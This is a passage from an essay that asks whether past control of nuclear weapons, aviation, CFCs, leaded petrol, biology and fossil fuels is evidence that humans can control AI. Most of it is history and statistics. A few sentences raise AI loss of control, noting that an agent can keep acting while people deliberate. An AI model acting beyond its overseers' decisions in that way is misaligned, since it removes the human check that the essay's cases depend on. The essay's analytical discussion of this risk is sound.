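On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003), each warhead had a yield of 15 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the American commanders hunting the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, American aircraft and destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface.

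In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intelligence team, recalls temperatures on board of 45 to 50 degrees and officers fainting one after another from bad air. The explosions felt like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. The batteries were almost flat, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. After consulting the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, he calmed down and brought the submarine to the surface.

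Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told a different story in 2012, according to National Security Archive (2022). In his version, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew low over it with searchlights, and Savitsky thought they were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

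The two accounts therefore differ on where Savitsky gave the order, what provoked it and whether it got through. Neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the tower. Arkhipov was, but when he spoke publicly in 1997 about that night, he said nothing about his own part in it and avoided the nuclear question. He said that a captain blinded by the lights could have dived on instinct, thinking he was under attack. In the popular version, which Arms Control Wonk (2010) repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire, but neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote.

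Drent doubts some of the submariners' recollections. They remembered gunfire from American aircraft, for example, but the carrier planes involved had no machine guns.

Communication failed more clearly than any other safeguard. The United States had told the Soviet government what the explosive signals meant. Drent writes that B-59 had received this information by radio from Moscow. But according to National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet commanders said in interviews that they had never received it. If Drent is right, the captain knew about the signals and still took them for an attack.

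The rules for using the torpedo were not clear either. According to one Russian account, only the defence minister could authorise its use, while others describe spoken instructions to fire if an American attack made a hole in the hull. Without contact with Moscow, a few exhausted officers had to make the decision. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that unreliable communications and broken equipment may have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis.

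### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it reported four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the alarm. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but he told his superiors it was false. He reasoned that an American surprise attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radar then detected no missiles. Investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system had registered as the flames of a launch.

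The warning system gave a false alarm, and Petrov correctly judged it to be false. But he could not have launched anything himself, and a wrong report from him might not have led to nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet leaders would have waited for more evidence than a satellite signal before launching. In 2006 the Russian government also said that no single system could have triggered a launch.

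Petrov put the odds that the alarm was false at about fifty-fifty. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought colleagues with a purely military education might have reported the alarm as real. Their superiors would then have had perhaps ten minutes to decide what to do, after a trained officer had told them missiles were coming. If Podvig is right, disaster was less likely even in that situation, but his argument depends on frightened, elderly leaders behaving as planners expected.

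### Two theories of accidents

These incidents belong to an older dispute about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand.

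Perrow thought that systems are dangerous when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex, but a lecturer's illness doesn't quickly cause other failures. In a nuclear power plant, the operators may have minutes to understand a combination of faults that nobody has seen before.

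On this theory, extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because they add parts that can fail and interact. Stricter discipline doesn't solve the problem either, because operators need to follow orders immediately to cope with tight coupling, but stop and think for themselves to cope with complexity. It is hard to train the same people to do both.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, was more optimistic. They studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, among them air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Crews on a carrier land fast jets on a short, moving deck, often at night, and many of the sailors are about twenty years old. The group found that such organisations share certain habits:

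- their leaders put safety ahead of other goals;
- they have backups for important people and equipment;
- they let junior staff stop an operation when they see a danger;
- they train constantly and learn from small errors.

People call this the high-reliability school. If it is right, good organisation can produce a long record without disaster, but if Perrow is right, such a record may only mean that the unlucky combination of faults has not occurred yet.

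### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining American nuclear forces. Their apparently excellent safety record made them a difficult case for Perrow's theory. Sagan searched archives and interviewed officers to find dangerous incidents and learn how the military had dealt with them.

He found many more than the public record suggested. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that sent pilots to their planes for war. Interceptors with nuclear weapons were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

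Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not working. Officers learned that the report was false when nothing exploded in Florida.

In his most striking case, a backup created a new danger. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 circling over its radar station at Thule in Greenland. If the station went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 the plane flying this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium,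 but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have cut off contact with the station and the plane at the same moment, as commanders expected a Soviet attack to do.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. The organisation often failed to learn, partly because officers had reason to hide mistakes that could damage their careers. The Soviet navy had the same problem. According to the National Security Archive's 2022 account, the submarine commanders left the events on B-59 out of their December 1962 report on the Cuban mission and kept them quiet for almost 40 years.

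La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that any organisation could avoid accidents forever. They had only asked how some have so few. Perrow's theory also has a problem, which is that it predicts a serious accident eventually but doesn't give a date, so decades without an accidental nuclear war cannot refute it. Sagan's evidence does refute the idea that there was no such war because things rarely went wrong.

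### Do near misses count for or against control?

A near miss is a potential catastrophe that people averted late or by chance. Chatham House, a British research institute, reviewed a series of nuclear near misses in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) and concluded that the world has been lucky. It found that on several occasions individuals prevented the use of nuclear weapons through their own decisions, often against protocol. It also warned that the popular image of the hotline makes communication in a crisis seem more dependable than it is.

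Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed dozens of alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents. With rare exceptions, he argues, the people in charge were careful, and the incidents were either not so close to nuclear war or very far from it. On this view, a near miss counts as a success, because somebody checked the false alarm and the system worked.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who also worked on the Chatham House report, proposes a definition of luck in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017). He counts people as lucky when something other than the methods meant to control the weapons prevented an explosion. That includes cases where disaster was avoided because those methods failed, as when an officer ignores a rule and following it would have made things worse.

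This definition makes the dispute partly a matter of evidence. Suppose a fault gets through three safeguards and the fourth stops it. Both sides can cite this case as support, so it matters whether more safeguards remained. In a robust system, other independent safeguards remain behind the fourth, and the outcome doesn't depend on who is on duty. People also report and fix the fault, so similar faults become rarer.

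By these standards, the three incidents differ. At Goldsboro, a safeguard worked as designed, but it was the last one left on that bomb. In Petrov's case, the radars and the political leadership were further checks after him, so nuclear war was less close than the legend of one man saving the world suggests, though still uncomfortably close. The B-59 incident looks most like luck, because the crew had no contact with the people who were supposed to control the weapon and, in Ketov's account, a blocked stairway helped prevent its use.

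The best evidence for control is what people did after accidents. The US Air Force ended its airborne alert flights in 1968, after the Thule crash. Engineers redesigned American bombs to make a fire or crash much less likely to arm them. The Defense Department's official list contains 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and the department has acknowledged none since. We would expect this if people were learning and not just lucky, though fewer flights with fewer bombs also helped. But people were still careless in 2007, when an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half.

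Any list of near misses is also incomplete because, as Bennett notes, governments still keep some cases secret. The known cases therefore give only a lower limit on the danger. But writers may choose the most frightening version of each story, as the history of B-59 suggests, which would make the danger look greater than it was.

On balance, people had partial control of nuclear weapons. They became better at preventing accidental explosions, and they reduced the arsenals by more than people in 1962 expected. But during 1962 they did not know where some of the weapons were, could not talk to some of the men who carried them, and misread several warnings. The good sense of junior officers helped a great deal, but nobody had designed a system that could rely on it.

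### Treaties and arsenals in 2026

Some of the controls from the Cold War and the 1990s have ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two largest arsenals then had no limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty was weak before it expired, because inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

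The number of usable nuclear warheads, the measure that matters most, is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total still fell, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of usable warheads increased in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert on ballistic missiles. China's arsenal is growing, though it has about 620 warheads, compared with more than 4,000 in Russia's military stockpile.

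Governments have also become more secretive, which makes problems harder to notice. Kristensen and Korda can no longer get official figures on American and Russian deployments through New START. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced early in 2026 that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing arsenals. Vladimir Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding. China refuses to join three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of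 the United States and Russia.

In February the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, which they had suspended in 2021. But by late 2026 the three largest nuclear powers had only a joint statement, which is a much weaker form of control than a treaty with limits and inspections. People still have to manage the danger of nuclear weapons every day, so it is not an example of a danger that humanity has already dealt with.

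### Why control was possible at all

Controls on nuclear weapons succeeded partly because the weapons are hard to build. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants, specialised equipment and usually years of work. Inspectors can visit the plants and measure the material. If bombs could be built without these plants and materials, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been very hard to enforce.

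Few countries had nuclear weapons, which also helped. The United States and Russia still hold about 86% of all warheads, so the two governments could agree on most of the reductions between themselves. They could do this despite distrusting each other, because each could count the other's missile silos by satellite and send inspectors to check the rest.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and instruments around the world detected all six of North Korea's tests. But a country may not need a full test to build a simple bomb. South Africa built six bombs without a full test, and the outside world learned the full story only after the government had dismantled them.

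Nuclear weapons do nothing by themselves unless they go off by accident. The torpedo on B-59 stayed where it was while Savitsky calmed down, but an AI agent can keep acting while the people in charge are still deciding what to do.

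## Which other dangerous technologies were brought under control, and how?

Few governments own nuclear weapons, and nobody uses them in daily life. But millions of people rely on most other dangerous technologies, and companies lose money when governments restrict them. Attempts to control the dangers of commercial aviation, ozone-destroying chemicals, leaded petrol, biology and fossil fuels have had very different results. We can compare these five cases by how people noticed the harm, how long they took to correct it, who could enforce the correction, and what harm the technology did in the meantime.

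### Commercial aviation

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, found no definite cause and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

The Royal Navy raised much of the first wreck from the seabed. Engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the cabin wall tore open near the corner of a window. Repeated flights had weakened the metal much sooner than the designers expected. The investigators published what they found, so other manufacturers could avoid the same mistake.

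Investigations of this kind are now routine. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Airlines also learn from near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, six weeks after a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The American authorities then set up a confidential reporting system, which protects pilots from some penalties if they report their own mistakes. The officers in Scott Sagan's study of nuclear forces had an incentive not to report theirs.

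Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying had become about 39 times safer.

Aviation safety regulation can still fail. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty data from a single sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. American regulators estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but they let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Governments grounded it only after a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

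### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s because, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier refrigerators, they were neither flammable nor poisonous. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that this chlorine acts as a catalyst, destroying ozone repeatedly. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage plants.

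Molina and Rowland based their warning that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and at first it led only to partial measures. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but industry kept using them in refrigerators and foams. Then in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual loss around the world, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

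Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. It required them only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger and companies developed substitutes, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

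The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the hole still opens every year, and its size depends partly on the weather. The World Meteorological Organization ranks the 2025 ozone loss among the least severe in over two decades (WMO (2026)), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, a NASA ozone researcher, estimates that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)).

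If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic recovery would come about 92 years after the first warning, even with one of the most successful treaties in history.

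The ozone layer's recovery also depends on continued monitoring. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In November 2026, the treaty's members could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

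There was luck in this case too. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone much more effectively than chlorine. If industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, he said, the world could have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

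### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who later helped invent CFC refrigerants, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Filling stations began to sell leaded petrol in 1923. Lead was already a well-known poison, and public health experts objected at once. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died in delirium after breathing the compound, and dozens more fell ill. Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters to try to show that it was safe.

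The makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research, most of which the government left to the industry. For about forty years the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead and car companies. He argued that because everybody had some lead in their body, a little was normal and harmless.

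The geochemist Clair Patterson found the error by accident. He was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, and lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that people in industrial countries carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The level Kehoe called normal was already the result of pollution. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues showed that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests.

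New pollution rules also helped to force a change away from leaded petrol. American cars needed catalytic converters to meet the rules, and lead ruins a converter. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Poorer countries took longer, and the British company Innospec admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the lead additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

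The problem therefore took almost a century to correct, although experts had warned of the danger from the beginning. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from car exhausts had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points each on average. The estimate depends on many assumptions, but even a fraction of that loss would be enormous.

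### Biological research and weapons

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some of them worried that bacteria with new genes might cause disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into formal guidelines the next year, and could withhold funding from laboratories that broke them.

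Asilomar is a rare case of people acting before anyone was hurt. But the experiments turned out to be much safer than the scientists had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. So the conference shows that scientists can agree to pause, but not that their precautions would have contained something truly dangerous.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. Its members promise not to develop or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the convention, but after signing, it expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

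In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples that later showed the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson, a leading American expert on biological weapons, had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. The wind carried the spores away from the city centre during the leak, or many more people might have died.

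Laboratories with no secret weapons programme have also had accidents. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox in Birmingham in 1978, a year after the last natural case. The virus had escaped from a laboratory in her building. Researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS at work in 2003 and 2004. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so people can't agree on what to correct.

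### Fossil fuels

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, and in 1965 scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about it. Fossil fuels produced about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1960. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports a projection of 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, more than four times the 1960 amount.

Global CO2 emissions are forecast to be 0.4% lower in 2026 than in 2025, the first fall since the pandemic year of 2020. But the change could range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, and much of the expected drop comes from the war in Iran, which has made oil scarce and expensive. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists small falls in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and emissions rose again after each one. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects them to rise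 again once the oil tensions end, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

If current policies continue, the world could be 2.8°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation (Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026)). To keep warming as little above 1.5°C as possible, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their latest pledges would cut emissions by only 11% to 15%, and nobody can force countries to keep them. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries make these pledges.

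But people have slowed the growth of carbon dioxide emissions. Total emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while their output grew. Libnanews' *Global CO2 emissions* (2026) reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles should offset about two-thirds of the extra emissions from rising demand in 2026. This shows some control, but emissions must fall a long way before the warming stops.

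### What the successes had in common

The table separates biological research from biological weapons because the two had such different results.

| Technology | How people noticed the harm | How long correction took | Who could enforce it | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | Crashes and pilots' reports | Months or years for each fault, decades overall | National regulators, who can ground aircraft | Thousands of deaths, but a falling risk per flight |
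| CFCs | A scientific warning in 1974, then the ozone hole in 1985 | 13 years to a treaty, about 92 to full recovery | Governments, through trade limits and funding | More ultraviolet light and some extra skin cancer |
| Leaded petrol | Workers' deaths in 1924, then studies of children | Almost 100 years | National governments | Widespread damage to health and intelligence |
| Genetic research | Scientists' own worries in 1974 | About two years | Funding bodies | None known |
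| Biological weapons | Defectors and the Sverdlovsk leak | More than a decade after the leak | Nobody, in practice | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk |
| Fossil fuels | Calculations, then measured warming | Still under way | National governments, but no world authority | Climate damage, and air pollution that kills at least a million people a year |

Aviation had the best conditions for learning. Crashes were terrible for the people on board, but none threatened humanity or even the airline industry, so engineers could study the wreckage, usually find the cause, and try again. Airlines also had their own reasons to cooperate, because people who are afraid of crashing don't buy tickets. By contrast, most of the harm from leaded petrol and fossil fuels fell on people who couldn't put that kind of pressure on the sellers.

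For a long time, researchers struggled to trace harm to leaded petrol. Everyone breathed the lead, so they had no unexposed people to compare with, and a child who loses a few IQ points looks like any other child. With CFCs, by contrast, scientists could measure the chlorine in the stratosphere and compare it with the loss of ozone.

A cheap substitute mattered in both cases. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs to the same customers, so they had less reason to fight the treaty. Refiners knew in the 1920s that alcohol also stopped engine knock, but General Motors could patent only the lead additive. Solar panels and batteries became cheap only in the last fifteen years or so, long after the world had built its economy on coal and oil.

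It also helped that few companies made CFCs, because governments could watch and bargain with them. But having few producers helps only if somebody can overrule them. Only a few companies were behind leaded petrol too, but they paid for most of the research on its safety.

In the two clearest failures, biological weapons and fossil fuels, no authority could make a state comply. The Soviet government broke the ban on biological weapons and was also one of the governments that judged violations. The power to enforce limits isn't enough on its own. For the first fifty years of leaded petrol, the American government could have restricted it and chose not to. Five cases can't tell us how much each condition matters, but they make it hard to credit humanity in general with the successes, because people kept putting lead in petrol during some of the same decades in which they were repairing the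 ozone layer.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British Royal Commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised.

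CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma well, because nobody in 1930 had a reason to worry about the stratosphere. They fit the second half less well, because rich countries gave them up in about twenty years, with good substitutes and a strict treaty, even though whole industries depended on them by 1974. Leaded petrol doesn't fit the first half, since experts foresaw the danger while the product was new, though they lacked the power to stop it.

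To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and reverse easily, and to keep alternatives available. This advice works best when the technology changes slowly. A CFC molecule was the same in 1987 as in 1930, so governments' delay did not make the chemistry harder to understand. Humans have done much worse against malaria parasites, which keep evolving while people look for a remedy.

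### Has anyone ever steered technology?

Some writers doubt that humans control technology at all. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the old fear that it has escaped human direction. He did not think machines have a will of their own, but he argued that people adapt their goals to the tools they have, and that many separate decisions add up to a result nobody chose. For example, road builders, employers and shops each made sensible choices that together left millions of people living where they can't buy bread without a car, though no government decided that they should.

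In *Humans Were Never in Control* (2026), subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", the commentator Richard Hanania responds to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who worries that AI could create enormous wealth and still leave most people with little to look forward to. She thinks people should be able to use AI to build a better world than that.

If humans never controlled technology, they have no record of control to support the claim that they can keep control of AI. An optimist could still argue that things went well without control, but that argument would rely on luck.

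A better reply is that people have steered particular technologies. An essay opposing a treaty to ban superintelligence, published in the magazine Persuasion, lists railways, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA among the advances that needed regulation. It argues that the most successful approaches combined clear government standards with procedures that kept companies' costs down. Aviation supports this well. The printing press, also on the list, is a poor example because European governments licensed and censored printers for centuries and still could not control what people printed.

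Winner's claim and this reply are compatible. Governments removed lead from petrol without deciding how many cars there should be, and made flying safe without deciding how much people should fly. People have mostly controlled technology by correcting specific faults, usually after someone was hurt. They have much less experience deciding in advance how a technology should affect society.

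## How much does having survived prove?

A long run of survival is evidence of low risk as long as conditions stay the same. If a bridge has carried lorries every day for fifty years, it will very probably carry another one tomorrow. But an engineer can infer much less from those fifty years about whether it will carry a lorry three times as heavy. The track-record argument relies on hundreds of thousands of years of human survival among predators and other natural dangers, but less than a century of survival with nuclear weapons.

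### Natural dangers

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's age to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes carry the same extinction rate μ every year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), which is tiny when both μ and t are large.

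If a species had a 1 in 14,000 chance of going extinct each year, it would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore regard it as almost certain that the natural extinction risk is lower than that. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in ten, so they are modestly confident that the risk is lower than this too. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

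These are upper limits, so the true risk may be lower. Other evidence is consistent with them. For example, asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in six million years.

Predators are one of these natural dangers, so the long record is good evidence that lions will not wipe out humanity. But the calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out man-made risks because our ancestors did not face them. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons can't show that nuclear weapons are safe.

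They use the Cuban missile crisis to show how much larger a man-made risk could be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together. They chose the one-in-a-thousand figure for illustration, and Kennedy's odds were a guess. They also say people should be slow to dismiss the risks of certain technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

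Humans are hard to wipe out partly because they live almost everywhere. As *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Being so widespread protects humans much better against extinction than against loss of control, because people on every continent could come to depend on the same few AI systems.

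### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

For short records, there is a simple rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose something has the same unknown risk p of happening every year, and that at the start we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of n safe years in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m safe years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more safe years will follow n safe ones:

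(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. With n = 81 past years and m = 1 future year, the chance of another year without nuclear use in war is 82/83, so the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon next year is 1.2%. With m = 100, the chance of a century without use is 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of use is 55%.

These numbers illustrate how little 81 years can prove and are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the assumption that all values of p were equally likely at the start. Statisticians often use another starting assumption, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Under it, the same 81 years imply a 0.6% chance of nuclear use next year and about a 33% chance within a century.

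We can avoid choosing a starting assumption by asking how likely 81 safe years would be at different levels of risk.

| Constant yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 safe years | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

The record rules out a constant 10% annual risk of nuclear use, because the chance of 81 safe years would then be only about 1 in 5,000. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out any constant risk above about 3.6% a year. But it hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, since 81 safe years are only about twice as likely at the lower risk. The difference matters a great deal, because the chance of nuclear use within a century is about 10% at the lower risk and about 63% at the higher.

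The risk has not been constant, either. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months. If most of the danger comes from a few severe crises, we should count crises instead of years, which gives us far fewer observations. After three such crises without nuclear use, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of nuclear use in the next one.

Laplace used his rule to estimate whether the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that someone who understands why it rises can be much more confident than the count of past sunrises allows. Similarly, an engineer who knows how a bomb's safety devices work can learn more from examining them than from counting years without a disaster. For superintelligence, there are no past years to count, so the rule's 50% chance of disaster in the first year only reflects its starting assumption.

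### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think that survival proves even less than these calculations suggest. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction on a planet is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and its inhabitants then survive for ten years. They had a 90% chance of surviving that long if the risk is 1%, but only a 0.1% chance if it is 50%. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, they should now think there is only about a 0.1% chance that the risk is 50%.

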